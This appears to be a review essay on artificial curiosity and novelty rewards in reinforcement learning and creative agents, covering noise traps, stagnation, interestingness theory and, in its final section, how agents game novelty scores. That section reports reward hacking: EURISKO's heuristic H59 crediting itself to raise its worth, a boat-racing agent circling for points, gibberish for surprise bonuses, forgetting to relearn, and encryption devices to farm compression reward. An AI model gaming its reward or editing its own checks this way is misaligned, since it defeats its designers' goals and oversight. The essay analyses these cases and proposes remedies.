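Surprisingly, an agent rewarded for one-step improvement ended with a higher error than an agent that moved at random. It measured its error on a pattern, trained on that pattern once, measured the error again and received the difference as its reward. Bhaskara and Wang explain that a single training step can greatly reduce the error on any cell, whether or not the cell is learnable.

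A self-organising map shows how this can happen. Suppose its best-matching unit has settled on uniform grey and a random image arrives at a distance of 16. The unit moves a tenth of the way towards it, and the distance falls to 14.4. This looks like progress of 1.6 when measured on the same image. But the next random image will be about 16 away, so the agent has learned nothing. It would be rewarded for the same false progress on every new image, while its reward for a fixed picture would fall as it learned the picture.

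Learning Progress Monitoring avoids this problem because it calculates the current error before the network has trained on the new observation. Bhaskara and Wang didn't test this method, so their result is evidence only against measuring improvement on a single sample. It isn't evidence against Schmidhuber's 1991 confidence network, which didn't rely on a single observation.

Random movement was also an unusually strong competitor. The grid had no walls, and the learnable half began next to the starting cell, so an agent could reach it by wandering. Bhaskara and Wang accept that random movement would do far worse in a maze. The final errors also overlapped, ranging from 2.39 to 3.42 for one-step improvement and from 2.03 to 3.08 for random movement.

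Another result doesn't fit their explanation that the reward for visiting rare cells did badly because it sent the agent to the noisy half too often. That agent spent more time in the learnable half than the random agent did, but still ended with more than twice the error. The agent with the lookup-table critic spent less time there than either and had one of the lowest errors. The order in which an agent visits the learnable cells, or how evenly it covers them, may matter as much as how long it spends in them.

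The experiment ran on a laptop and used a world of only 900 cells. Nobody yet knows how well the critic would estimate noise from camera images or in a video game, where the same scene rarely appears twice.

### Noisy rooms

Two other studies placed a noisy region in an environment that the agent had to explore. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) used a maze of four rooms with a goal in one corner. In one room, the agent's observation included a number that changed at random on every step. The study compared random network distillation with an algorithm that has no novelty reward and instead moves towards states whose learned features are similar to the goal's.

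The agent with random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it found the goal. It also visited 91% of all combinations of position and random number, compared with 36% for the other agent. High coverage is a bad sign here because most of those combinations differ only in the random number.

The noise had much less effect on whether the agents reached the goal. Success fell by about 11% with random network distillation and about 8% with the other algorithm. An outside reward for reaching the goal probably kept the drop small, since it gave the curious agent a reason to leave the room. The comparison also favours the goal-seeking algorithm, because ignoring everything else helps only when the designer already knows what the agent should find.

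*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) kept an exploration reward but changed the features. Its network learns which later states tend to follow from a state and an action, and the agent gets more reward when its future is hard to predict from those features. Fresh static doesn't help predict later states, so training doesn't push the network to represent it. In a grid of 256 by 256 cells with a noisy region, the agent eventually covered every cell. Mohamed and colleagues didn't run any other method in that grid, so the test doesn't show whether the noise would have trapped a simpler agent.

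## Escalation and stagnation

Even an agent that ignores noise stops getting reward from what it has learned, because that material is no longer novel and yields no further progress. The agent then has to move on to something else. It might come to need stranger and stranger things, or it might run out of things to learn and keep running without discovering anything.

"Escalation" can mean three things, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. Each new artefact may lie farther from the agent's memory than the last one did. The artefacts may become more complex, so that each takes more bits to describe. Or the agent's frontier may move, so that it keeps making unfamiliar artefacts, each as far from its memory as the last one was.

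Suppose a composer writes the same tune one semitone higher in every new piece. The tenth piece is far from the first, but the steps are all the same size and the tune is no more complex. If the composer moves the tune up by one semitone, then two, then four, the steps get larger but the complexity stays the same. If each new piece instead adds one more independent voice, the music gets more complex, even if every piece differs from the previous one by the same amount.

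### Why a fixed preference keeps an agent moving

An agent with a fixed preferred novelty and a memory that learns has to keep changing its artefacts, but the changes don't have to get larger. Suppose its memory is a single unit that moves a tenth of the way towards each artefact, and its preferred novelty is 11, as in the earlier worked example. If the agent repeats an artefact three times, its hedonic score drops from 0.905 to about 0.50.

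To keep the novelty at 11, the agent only has to make up the distance that the unit gains on it, which is 1.1 per step. More generally, if the unit moves a share η of the way towards each artefact and the agent moves directly away from it by a distance v per step, the novelty settles at

g = v/η

A memory that learns twice as fast forces the agent to move 2.2 per step instead of 1.1, but that distance stays constant too.

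The steps grow only if the agent's preferred novelty rises. In *The Digital Clockwork Muse*, the greatest possible distance between two edge maps is 32. If the preferred novelty rose by 5% with every work, it would pass that limit after 22 works, and the agent could no longer find anything novel enough. The agents in that simulation had fixed preferences. Groups that preferred more novelty made more complex images, but this doesn't mean that any one group's images grew more complex over time.

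Constant movement doesn't guarantee new discoveries either. The agent with one unit could alternate forever between two artefacts that are 20.9 apart. The unit would stay between them, so each artefact would have a novelty of 11 every time it appeared. A larger memory would normally prevent this, because each artefact would get its own unit and become boring.

*A Training-Free Novelty Detection Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Social Creativity Simulations* (Motz, Verhoef and Saunders, 2026) simulates societies of 50 to 250 agents that make images and are designed to move on from familiar ones. Before each step, every agent rescores its current image using its updated memory, so it loses interest in an image that doesn't change. The images' novelty averaged only 0.3 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the average agent preferred 0.5. Each agent makes a new image by combining its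 current one with another from its own memory, so the result tends to resemble what it already knows. An agent may therefore prefer more novelty than its method of making images allows.

The simulation can't show whether novelty rose or fell in the long run because the program keeps rescaling novelty against recent values, as in Motz's thesis. It also sets the sharing threshold so that about a fifth of recent images pass, however dull they are. Motz and colleagues suggest letting preferences drift as a next step. This would let researchers study larger jumps if the program also measured novelty on a fixed scale.

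### Martindale's claim that art escalates

Martindale believed that human art does escalate because, under his Law of Novelty, artists must keep raising the arousal potential of their work. *The Muse and the Clockwork in the Clockwork Muse* (2015), a retrospective review of his work, describes the theory as Darwinian. Artists produce variation, and selection depends partly on how much pleasure a work gives. Artists find more unusual ideas by relying more on "primary process", the free association of dreams, or less on "secondary process", the logical thinking of waking life. The theory predicts trends in arousal potential, primary process and style.

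He tested it mainly by content analysis, which means counting features of texts, including poems, short stories, popular song lyrics and literary criticism. For poetry, a program counted words associated with each kind of thinking. His index of arousal potential combined several measures of variability, such as how much word length varied and how many words occurred only once. In *The Clockwork Muse*, he reported that the index had risen over several centuries of English poetry, while the share of dreamlike words rose and fell as styles changed.

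Martindale also ran experiments that imitated literary change, in which people completed similes such as "A pencil is like …". One person compared the pencil to a yellow cigarette. For painting, the retrospective shows a sequence of four works: a realistic village scene by Greuze (1761), a mythological scene by Moreau (1864), a surrealist landscape by Tanguy (1927) and an abstract painting by Pollock (1950). This illustrates the claim but doesn't test it, because someone else could choose four paintings that show a different trend. Twenty years after Pollock's painting, for instance, photorealists were copying photographs in minute detail.

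In *The Evolution and End of Art as Hegelian Tragedy*, Martindale argues that a work of art has to be novel and communicate something. If the theory is right that unpredictability has to keep rising, art will eventually become incomprehensible, and the art form will die out.

This argument requires the public to get used to each level of unpredictability and demand a higher one. In the terms of the worked example, its preferred novelty has to rise. Habituation to particular works isn't enough to make unpredictability rise without limit. A public tired of poems about shepherds might be content with equally predictable poems about steam engines, in which case poets would have to keep changing their subjects but wouldn't have to make their poems harder to understand.

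Martindale's poetry data can't establish this. His index measured variety within each poem, which is closer to complexity than to distance from earlier poems, so a rise in the index doesn't show that poets took larger jumps. The rise could also have other causes. English gained many words over those centuries, which gave later poets more rare words to choose from. The poets people still read are mostly those whom later critics admired, and critics may favour poets who broke with convention. The trend is also only one historical sequence, however many poems it contains.

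Cinema offers a more direct test for larger jumps, because Sreenivasan compared each film's keywords with those of all earlier films. Median novelty fell slightly between 1929 and 1945 and rose in the mid-1960s, when the directors of the American New Wave changed Hollywood's themes and style. But the distribution of scores was similar in all seven decades, and its peak always lay between 0.53 and 0.63. Scores on a second measure, based on how rarely two keywords had appeared together, always peaked between 0.87 and 0.93. Film-makers kept finding new material, but their jumps from earlier films did not grow much, which looks like a moving frontier.

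However, this stability depends partly on the scale. Sreenivasan divided each film's average surprise by the highest value possible at the time, which grows with the number of earlier films. A score of 0.58 therefore means about 5.8 bits of surprise per keyword after 1,000 earlier films, but about 8.3 bits after 20,000. Dividing by the maximum makes films from different years comparable, but it can hide a rise in surprise measured in bits.

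The dip before 1945 fits Martindale's theory better than the long-run stability does. Sreenivasan attributes the dip to block booking, which practically guaranteed that any film from a major studio would be shown. If cinemas show films whether or not they offer anything new, the public has less power to punish repetition.

### What novelty search showed about complexity

Complexity might also rise for a reason that has nothing to do with audiences: there are only so many simple things to do. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, based an algorithm called novelty search on this idea. It evolves neural networks that control robots, but selects them for behaving differently from earlier robots instead of for getting closer to a goal. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours:

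ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. The formula has no preferred level of novelty, so a larger distance always scores higher.

Rewarding novelty might increase complexity. For example, simulated two-legged robots fall over at first, and the search rewards each new way of falling. Once the population has tried most of these, a robot can be novel only by staying upright for a while, and later only by walking. Lehman and Stanley combined the search with NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so the population tends to find simple behaviours before complex ones.

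Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with the usual method, which selects robots for how close they come to a maze's exit or how far they walk. Both methods used NEAT with the same settings. In the mazes, novelty search compared robots only by where they ended up.

| Result | Novelty search | Selection for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Easier maze: robots tested before one reached the exit | 18,274 | 56,334 |
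| Easier maze: connections in the successful network | 24.6 | 66.7 |
| Harder maze: successful runs out of 40 | 39 | 3 |
| Walking: average distance of the best robot | 4.04 m | 2.88 m |
| Walking: connections in the best network | 87.5 | 272.9 |

Novelty search did so well in the harder maze because the dead ends there lead close to the exit. Selection for closeness to the exit traps the population in these dead ends, while novelty search gives robots little reward for stopping in them once several others have done so.

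The evidence for rising complexity is much weaker. Novelty search found solutions with about a third as many connections, which Lehman and Stanley interpret as a more efficient climb towards complexity. But the sizes of the final networks don't show how complexity changed during a run, and NEAT adds connections whatever the researcher selects for. A better test would compare how networks grow under novelty search and when NEAT chooses parents at random. Even then, network size only limits how complex a robot's behaviour can be, since a large network can also produce simple behaviour.

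Lehman and Stanley admit that endless novelty can be dull. A robot can always stop a fraction of a millimetre from where any earlier robot stopped, so the search can continue long after it has found the exit. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the harder maze, robots could count as novel by wandering off into empty space, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then found the exit in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 runs in which selection for the goal succeeded.

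*AI-GAs* (2019) draws a similar conclusion on a larger scale. It says that searching for novelty can solve problems that searching for a goal can't, but that rewarding novelty alone probably wouldn't reproduce the explosion of complexity in the history of life. It describes a varied set of niches, with organisms that can live in each, as essential to that explosion.

### How interest runs out

A frontier can keep moving forever only if there are always new regions to explore. Suppose an agent stores every artefact, its preferred novelty is 11, and the possible artefacts lie on a circle with a circumference of 110. It can make ten artefacts spaced 11 apart. After that, no point on the circle is more than 5.5 from a stored artefact, so the best available score falls from 0.905 to about 0.08. The agent can continue to fill the gaps, but no later artefact will score higher than that. Linkola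 and colleagues' spirograph agents came close to this state when a strict veto left them with few acceptable patterns.

An agent rewarded for learning can also run out of reward if the remaining patterns are too difficult for it, even in a world with no hard limit on novelty. The reward can return, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge when Hou and colleagues' agent reached something new to learn.

Simulated ecosystems have stagnated too. In Tierra, a program from the early 1990s, small self-copying programs competed for space and time on a virtual computer. Parasites evolved, then programs immune to them, and in several runs the cycle repeated. But Lehman and Stanley report that Tierra and similar systems all struggled to keep producing novelty. In PolyWorld, where simulated creatures learned to flock and forage, innovation also seemed to slow eventually.

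An agent with limited memory may appear to avoid stagnation by forgetting. *BR-NS* (2021) warns that a badly chosen memory limit makes novelty search cycle through behaviours it has seen before and never reach new areas. The agent that alternates between two artefacts is an extreme case. But forgetting isn't always harmful. When Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to the latest 250 entries, novelty search still solved the harder maze in all 40 runs and took about as long as it had without the limit. They suggest that the population may have moved too far to return to the behaviours it had forgotten.

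### Losing the way back

An agent can also stagnate while plenty of novelty remains. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues identified this problem, named it detachment, and designed the Go-Explore algorithm to solve it.

Suppose two long corridors lead from an agent's starting room, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each new room. It explores 40 rooms on the left before the game ends and it returns to the start. The next new room on the left is now behind 40 familiar ones that give no reward. If the agent values a reward 10% less for each step it has to wait, that room is worth only about 0.015 at the start. The first room on the right is worth 1, so the agent turns right. It may later forget how to get through the left corridor, and then it will have no reward to guide it back.

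Habituation with recovery, as in Merrick and Maher's agents, would help a little, because the familiar rooms would become interesting again. But rooms the agent had explored completely would become interesting too.

Random exploration also makes long routes hard to complete. If each action has a 1% chance of being random, an agent will finish a route of 400 actions without a random one in fewer than 2% of attempts. In a dangerous game, a single random action may kill the agent.

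Go-Explore stores the places the agent has reached and how it got there. It chooses a stored place, returns the agent to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. In 2019, it averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge without any knowledge specific to the game, almost four times the previous best. This version usually returned to a place by restoring a saved state of the game, which a robot in the real world can't do. A version published in 2021 could instead train the agent to find its own way back.

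Returning to earlier places is useful only if the algorithm can tell which ones are worth revisiting. Go-Explore chose them with simple rules, such as preferring places it had rarely visited. A 2024 version used a large language model to choose instead.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, acknowledge that using a language model to judge what is interesting has worked in practice, but doubt that it will be enough. Such a model has learned what people find worthwhile, but an artificial agent may learn most from something else. The model also has no special ability to identify which data it could itself learn to compress better.

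### Does past progress predict more?

Herrmann and Schmidhuber look for the answer in the agent's own record of progress. They want a forecast the agent can use before it puts in more effort, so they define "interestingness" as the compression progress the agent can still expect. Schmidhuber's original definition referred to the progress the agent is making now.

They treat what the agent already knows, together with the new object, as one long string of bits. They describe this string in two parts. The model is a set of strings that includes this one, and the index picks it out of the set. Adding one bit to the model can always halve the set, which saves one bit in the index and leaves the total length unchanged. A breakthrough occurs when a slightly longer model shrinks the set by much more, so the total length falls.

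The agent has tried models up to some length t and made its last breakthrough at a model length of m. The difference, t − m, is the stagnation length. Under two of the three assumptions that Herrmann and Schmidhuber examine, the chance of a further breakthrough is

2^(−(t − m) + O(log n))

where n is the original length of the string and O(log n) stands for terms that grow no faster than its logarithm. Setting those terms aside, each additional unit of stagnation halves the chance.

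The halving comes from counting strings. If the shortest description of a string has k bits and its last breakthrough comes at a model length of m, the remaining k − m bits hold random detail. There are about 2^(k − m) such strings. Delaying the last breakthrough by one bit leaves one fewer bit for random detail, which halves the number of strings. So after a long stagnation, strings with no regularity left to find far outnumber those that still contain an undiscovered one.

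For example, an agent might have compressed two 1,000-bit objects to 600 bits each after trying models of up to 160 bits for both. With the first object, it saved all 400 bits in one breakthrough at a model length of 100. With the second, it saved 360 bits early on and another 40 at a model length of 150. The stagnation lengths are 60 and 10, so the second object is about 2⁵⁰ times as likely to yield another breakthrough, even though its latest one was ten times smaller. The logarithmic terms could change either chance by a factor of 1,000 or more, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10, but they probably wouldn't cancel out a factor of 2⁵⁰.

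Herrmann and Schmidhuber find that most of the expected progress lies just beyond the point the agent has reached, so if an object is worth more study, a little more effort will probably show it.

### How the answer depends on the world

Calculating a probability requires a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each string was in the first place. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors.

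| Prior | Strings it makes more likely | Chance of a further breakthrough | Expected saving if one occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Short strings | Halves with each unit of stagnation | About 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | Strings that a short program can produce | Also halves, but from a higher level | About half the remaining gap |
| Speed | Strings that a short and fast program can produce | Close to zero | About half the remaining gap |

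The remaining gap is the length of the current description minus the length of the models already tried, which is 440 bits for both objects in the example. Under the Length Prior, all strings of the same length are equally likely. Each extra bit of hidden saving halves the number of strings, so large savings are rare and the average saving is only about 2 bits. Under the Algorithmic Prior, strings with shorter descriptions are more likely, which exactly cancels their rarity. A saving of 300 bits is therefore as likely as a saving of 3 bits, and the average saving is 220 bits.

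For the first object, another breakthrough is about 439 times as likely under the Algorithmic Prior as under the Length Prior. It would also be about 110 times as large on average, so the expected progress is about 48,000 times as great. But even under the Algorithmic Prior, a breakthrough is very unlikely after 60 units of stagnation.

Under the Speed Prior, further progress is almost impossible because the remaining regularities would take too long to compute. This result reflects the extreme measure of time that Herrmann and Schmidhuber use to make their results independent of any particular computer. They translate model length into running time with the busy beaver function, the longest time a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. In a version that counts the states of a simple machine instead of the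 bits of a program, the limit rises from 107 steps for four states to 47,176,870 for five. A unit of stagnation therefore has no fixed equivalent in hours or training steps.

### Tests with small programs

Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every short program in three very simple systems to check whether the pattern holds at realistic running times. All three systems can carry out any computation, given enough space and time.

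The experiments ran about 120 million tag systems, each of which repeatedly deletes the first two letters of a word and adds new letters at the end, according to rules for the first letter. They also ran Rule 110, which updates each cell in a row of black and white cells based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, from about 34 million starting patterns on a row of 512 cells. The last set of experiments used Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight instructions. It left out the instruction that reads input and covered all 2.3 billion programs of up to 11 instructions, with a limit of 100,000 steps each.

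For every output that several programs could produce, they recorded the shortest program that finished within each time limit. A longer limit sometimes revealed a shorter program, which counted as progress. They then measured how much progress remained after different periods without any. In all three systems, outputs that had recently shown progress had more to come on average, and the remaining progress shrank the longer they went without any. The remaining progress was again greater under the Algorithmic Prior than under the Length Prior. Under the Speed Prior, more progress remained than the theory predicts, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

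These tests are encouraging but limited. A Brainfuck program of 11 instructions contains only about 31 bits, which leaves little room for a long series of breakthroughs. The limit of 100,000 steps also partly determines the result, because an output that has stagnated almost until the limit has hardly any time left to improve. The early part of each curve is therefore more informative than its end. The researchers also found the shortest programs by trying every possible program, which a learning agent can't do. A neural network may stagnate because its training is stuck, even though the data contain an obvious pattern.

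The dependence on the prior matters even more. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that some things, such as living organisms, the weather and the Mandelbrot set, reward study at every level of detail. For these, a long history of discoveries may be a better sign of future progress than the date of the latest one. Nobody has yet defined a prior that favours such things. An agent could also learn from experience which kinds of object are worth further study. A mathematician who has made no progress on a proof for a month may have good reasons to continue that the lack of progress alone doesn't reveal.

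### Recent gains or large gains

Many existing systems rank tasks by the size of recent gains. Herrmann and Schmidhuber cite MAGELLAN (Gaven et al., 2025) as an example. In MAGELLAN, an agent built on a language model learns to estimate its chance of success at each of many goals. It compares each estimate with an earlier one and tends to practise the goals whose estimates have changed most. It bases its estimates on the goals' wording, so progress on one goal can also raise its estimated progress on similar goals it hasn't tried.

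The two approaches agree more often than this contrast suggests. A system that measures only recent gains would soon lose interest in the object that yielded 400 bits long ago. They disagree when an agent has recently improved a lot at one task and a little at another. A system like MAGELLAN would prefer the task with the larger gain, while under Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theory the size of the gain makes almost no difference.

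A large gain in a skill can even be a sign that little improvement is left. If an agent's success rate at a goal has just risen from 10% to 90%, it can rise by at most another 10 percentage points, while a rate that has risen from 10% to 20% can still rise by 80. With compression, the agent can't tell how much improvement is left, because it doesn't know how short the shortest description is.

But noise can more easily distort a rule based only on recency. In Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theory, a shorter description is always real progress, but an agent that estimates its success from a handful of attempts will sometimes seem to improve by luck, and each lucky streak would reset the stagnation length to zero. Herrmann and Schmidhuber recommend tracking how recently "substantial" progress occurred, so the agent would need a threshold for how large a gain must be to count. If the threshold is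 too low, the agent will keep returning to tasks it can't learn, and if it's too high, the agent will give up on tasks where it is improving slowly.

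## How agents game a novelty signal

A lucky streak can raise an agent's measured progress. Reinforcement learning can then turn the agent's behaviour during the streak into a habit, because it strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, whether or not the agent learns anything.

An agent games a novelty or progress score when it raises the score without achieving what the designer wanted the score to track. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a well-known example from outside curiosity research. An agent in a boat-racing game earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It learned to circle a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

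An agent games a score when it scores high without doing what the designer wanted. An agent fixated on noise does this if the score is prediction error. By contrast, an agent that studies the digits of π without finding the rule has simply failed to learn. Compression progress gives it no reward, so its score is correct. An agent can game a score without intending to, but the definition depends on what the designer wanted, which isn't always clear.

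An agent can exploit the way the score is calculated, its own ability to forget, or its control over the data it receives.

### A heuristic that credited itself

Some of the oldest examples come from programs that looked for interesting mathematics. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, which started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, and used 242 heuristics (rules of thumb) to invent and study new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM could have up to 4,000 tasks waiting, and it chose among them by an interestingness score. The heuristics assigned this score, which was unrelated to compression.

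AM had 43 heuristics for assessing how interesting a concept was. Colton, Bundy and Walsh report in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* that 33 of them passed on interestingness from elsewhere. One, for example, raised the score of any concept closely related to a very interesting one. Lenat wanted the scores to spread, so this wasn't gaming. But a user could mark a concept as interesting by naming it, and the heuristics then directed AM's attention to related concepts, so AM's apparent taste was partly its user's.

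Heuristics that pass scores between concepts and conjectures can also inflate those scores. One heuristic made a concept more interesting if there were interesting conjectures about it, and another made a conjecture more interesting if it was about a very interesting concept. Suppose each heuristic passes on half of any increase. If a user adds 100 points to a concept, the conjecture gains 50 and returns 25, and the concept's total gain levels off at about 133 as the exchange repeats. If each heuristic passes on the full increase, both scores grow forever without any new mathematics. Colton and colleagues don't report that this happened in AM, so it's only a possibility.

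In Lenat's next program, EURISKO, a heuristic did game its score. EURISKO treated heuristics as concepts, so it could invent new ones and evaluate them like any other concept. Each heuristic had a "worth" between 0 and 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been to the program. Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that one of the first heuristics the program invented, H59, quickly reached 999. Nobody could see why at first, but H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a conjecture of high worth.

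Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards he added. He eventually moved a small part of the code to a level that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

Any score that relies on a record the agent can edit, whether it measures worth or novelty, has the same weakness. EURISKO's ratings of weapons for a space-war game had a firmer basis because it tested fleets in simulated battles. The worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 as ships that carried them kept losing. The guns couldn't alter the battle results, although a heuristic with access to the code could still have changed their worth.

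Lenat also describes a heuristic that called for deleting every heuristic the program had invented. EURISKO selected it as one of the first to delete, which solved the problem. This could happen for the same reason the gaming could, because the heuristics were able to act on one another and on themselves, but it wasn't gaming, since no score rose.

### Incoherent text as novelty

Some training methods for language models give a novelty bonus for unlikely tokens (words or parts of words). Yang and colleagues warn that a model can inflate this bonus by producing incoherent text. They report no experimental demonstration of this, but a short calculation shows why it could happen.

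Suppose a typical token in a fluent answer has a probability of one in eight, which is a surprise of 3 bits. Meta's language model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If a model picked tokens from this vocabulary uniformly at random, their average surprise would be at least log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. A reward for surprise alone would therefore favour gibberish over fluent answers.

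The bonus for random gibberish wouldn't shrink with training. A model that chooses every token at random can't predict its own next token better than chance, so its average surprise stays at 17 bits per token. The bonus would shrink if the model kept repeating one nonsense phrase, because training would make that phrase more likely and therefore less surprising.

An inverted-U hedonic function wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose it peaks at an average surprise of 5 bits per token. Pure gibberish would score badly, but the model could reach 5 bits by replacing about one token in seven of its fluent answer with a random one:

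(6/7 × 3) + (1/7 × 17) = 5

The result would score as moderately novel but be no more creative than the original answer. This estimate doesn't account for each random token making the next words harder to predict, so even fewer random tokens might be enough.

### Forgetting in order to learn again

An agent rewarded for compression progress might also exploit its own memory. This is an inference from the definition of progress, not a reported experimental result.

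Suppose a fixed set of data takes 1,000 bits to encode. The agent learns a rule that reduces this to 400, forgets most of the rule, so that the encoding length rises to 900, and then learns the rule again. The table shows the reward under three ways of counting progress.

| Step | Cost afterwards | Losses count against gains | Only gains count | Any change counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | 400 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
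| Forget | 900 | −500 | 0 | 500 |
| Learn again | 400 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | | 600 | 1,100 | 1,600 |

If losses count, the total reward is always the number of bits needed to store the data at the start minus the number needed at the end, so forgetting and relearning adds nothing. If only gains count, each cycle adds another 500 bits. After 100 cycles, the agent's total reward would be 50,600 bits, from data that originally took only 1,000 bits to store.

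Chartouny and colleagues' absolute measure makes the problem worse. It ignores the direction of a change, so the agent also earns 500 bits for forgetting. A designer could still use the absolute change to choose what the agent should look at and the signed change to set its reward.

Discounting later rewards makes the cycle's total reward slightly negative when losses count, because the penalty comes first. If the agent values a reward 10% less for each step of delay, it loses 500 by forgetting now and gains the equivalent of 450 by relearning one step later, for a net loss of 50.

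An agent that measures progress only on what it is currently studying doesn't record what it forgets. It can learn one subject, forget it while studying another, and then return to the first, recording a gain on every visit. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, so the agent wouldn't need any special ability to erase its memory. Schmidhuber's formula avoids this by re-encoding the whole history, but practical systems have used only parts of it.

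Another solution is to store the fewest bits the agent has ever needed to encode each set of data and reward it only for beating that record. In the example, it would earn 600 bits the first time and nothing for relearning. But it would then have no incentive to recover useful knowledge it had lost.

Agents with a hedonic function can also get higher scores by forgetting, and sometimes their designers want them to. In Merrick and Maher's game characters, an event's novelty recovers while the event is absent. With Merrick's settings, novelty rises from its minimum to about 0.5, where the event's score peaks, after only two time steps of absence. A character could therefore keep its scores high by rotating through a few familiar events. This is useful in a game village, where a smith ought to return to the forge, but it would be gaming in an agent meant to make discoveries.

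### Encrypted zeros and a late key

Even an agent that never forgets might be able to make its data more compressible. Schmidhuber presented his theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The journal The New Atlantis reported that he described science and art as ways of discovering how to compress more, with caricature as one example. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that Schmidhuber offered compression progress as the goal to give an AI, and recalls objecting in the question session.

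He objected that such an AI would do better by building devices than by doing science or art. Each device would choose a random secret key, use it to encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros, show the AI the encrypted stream, and later reveal the key.

Suppose the stream is a million zeros and the key has 128 bits. Without the key, the encrypted stream looks random, so storing it takes a million bits. With the key, the AI needs only the 128 bits and perhaps another 1,000 to describe the cipher and the zeros. This saves almost 999,000 bits, about 100 times as many as the physicist in the earlier example saved by discovering Newton's law. The AI can then build another device with a new key.

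The device has to choose the key because the AI's history includes its own actions. If the AI chose the key, it could compress the stream at once and would have nothing to discover.

Little else could earn the agent more reward. An agent can't save more bits than it originally took to store the data, and the device lets it save nearly all of them. To earn more, another activity would have to supply compressible data faster.

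One reply is that the AI would get used to the trick, but that depends on how it encodes its history. Schmidhuber's formula compares the old and new compressors on the same data, which by then include the key. Suppose the compressor works on the history as a whole and has learned from the first device to try any key it finds on any data that look random. When the second key arrives, the old compressor can already use it to shorten the second stream. The new compressor does no better, so the reward for repeating the trick is close to zero.

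Now suppose the AI encodes each bit by predicting it from earlier bits. The key arrives after the stream, so the old predictor can't use it, and the stream still takes a million bits to encode. But the AI can train a new predictor that stores the key and predicts the whole stream correctly from the beginning. This saves almost a million bits every time, because the AI can know that a key will arrive without knowing what it is. The reply therefore fails for this kind of agent.

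Even an agent that encodes its history as a whole could get more reward by building devices that generate a new type of puzzle each time, so that no method it had already learned would solve the next one. But the more varied the puzzles became, the more this would resemble recreational mathematics, and the harder it would be to call it gaming.

Another reply is that decryption takes computing time. The version of the theory that accounts for time adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of steps. If decrypting the stream takes 100 million steps, the penalty is only about 27 bits, which is negligible against a saving of almost a million. A penalty of one bit per 100 steps would cancel the saving, but it would also discourage genuine discoveries that need long calculations.

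Building the devices also takes time and materials, which an agent with other goals might put to better use. This limits the reward the agent can get per hour from the trick, but doesn't give it a reason to prefer science.

The objection still concerns a hypothetical agent. A neural network that learns by small adjustments would probably treat well-encrypted data as noise and gain nothing even when given the key, because it would have to carry out the decryption exactly. The trick is therefore a problem only for much better learners.

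Unlike H59, the AI in Yudkowsky's example doesn't falsify anything, because the data really do become more compressible. It games the score only because Schmidhuber hoped compression progress would lead to science and art. If compression progress is one reward among several, this may not matter much, but it looks inadequate as the only goal of a very capable agent.

### Agents that return to danger

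Some agents trained with random network distillation, which rewards unfamiliar observations, seemed to game this reward. Burda and colleagues noticed that in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent often collected all the points it could reliably get and then stayed near dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in Pitfall!, another Atari game.

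Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations are hard to get into, so the agent has experienced them less often than safe ones. Its bonus for them would then stay high. *HAC Explore* (2021) describes the method as a simple way to measure how often an agent has visited a state. If the bonus is meant to measure that, an agent that jumps over a skull is not gaming it, because the situation is rare in the agent's experience.

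If the designer wanted the agent to discover new rooms, however, the score no longer serves that purpose, because the agent keeps earning a bonus in a room it already knows. It may still be learning something useful, such as how to time a jump, which would help it get past the skull later.

Measuring the bonus during these episodes would help settle the question. If it falls as the agent practises, the agent is exploring something unfamiliar and should eventually move on. If it stays high after thousands of similar jumps, the network that produces the bonus isn't learning from them, and the agent is being rewarded for jumps that are no longer new. If it falls and the agent keeps jumping anyway, something other than the bonus must be causing the behaviour. Burda and colleagues offer their explanation only as a possibility, and calling the behaviour gaming would go beyond their evidence.

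### Remedies and the new openings they create

No single remedy covers all these cases.

| Behaviour | Evidence | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A heuristic credits itself | Observed in EURISKO | Code that the agent can't modify |
| A model writes incoherent text for a bonus | Argued by Yang and colleagues | A measure of meaning, or a check on correctness |
| An agent forgets and relearns | Derived from the definition of progress | Counting losses on all the data, or rewarding only new records |
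| An agent builds encryption devices | Argued by Yudkowsky | Encoding the history as a whole, or adding other goals |
| An agent keeps returning to danger | Observed, but possibly not gaming | Depends on the cause |

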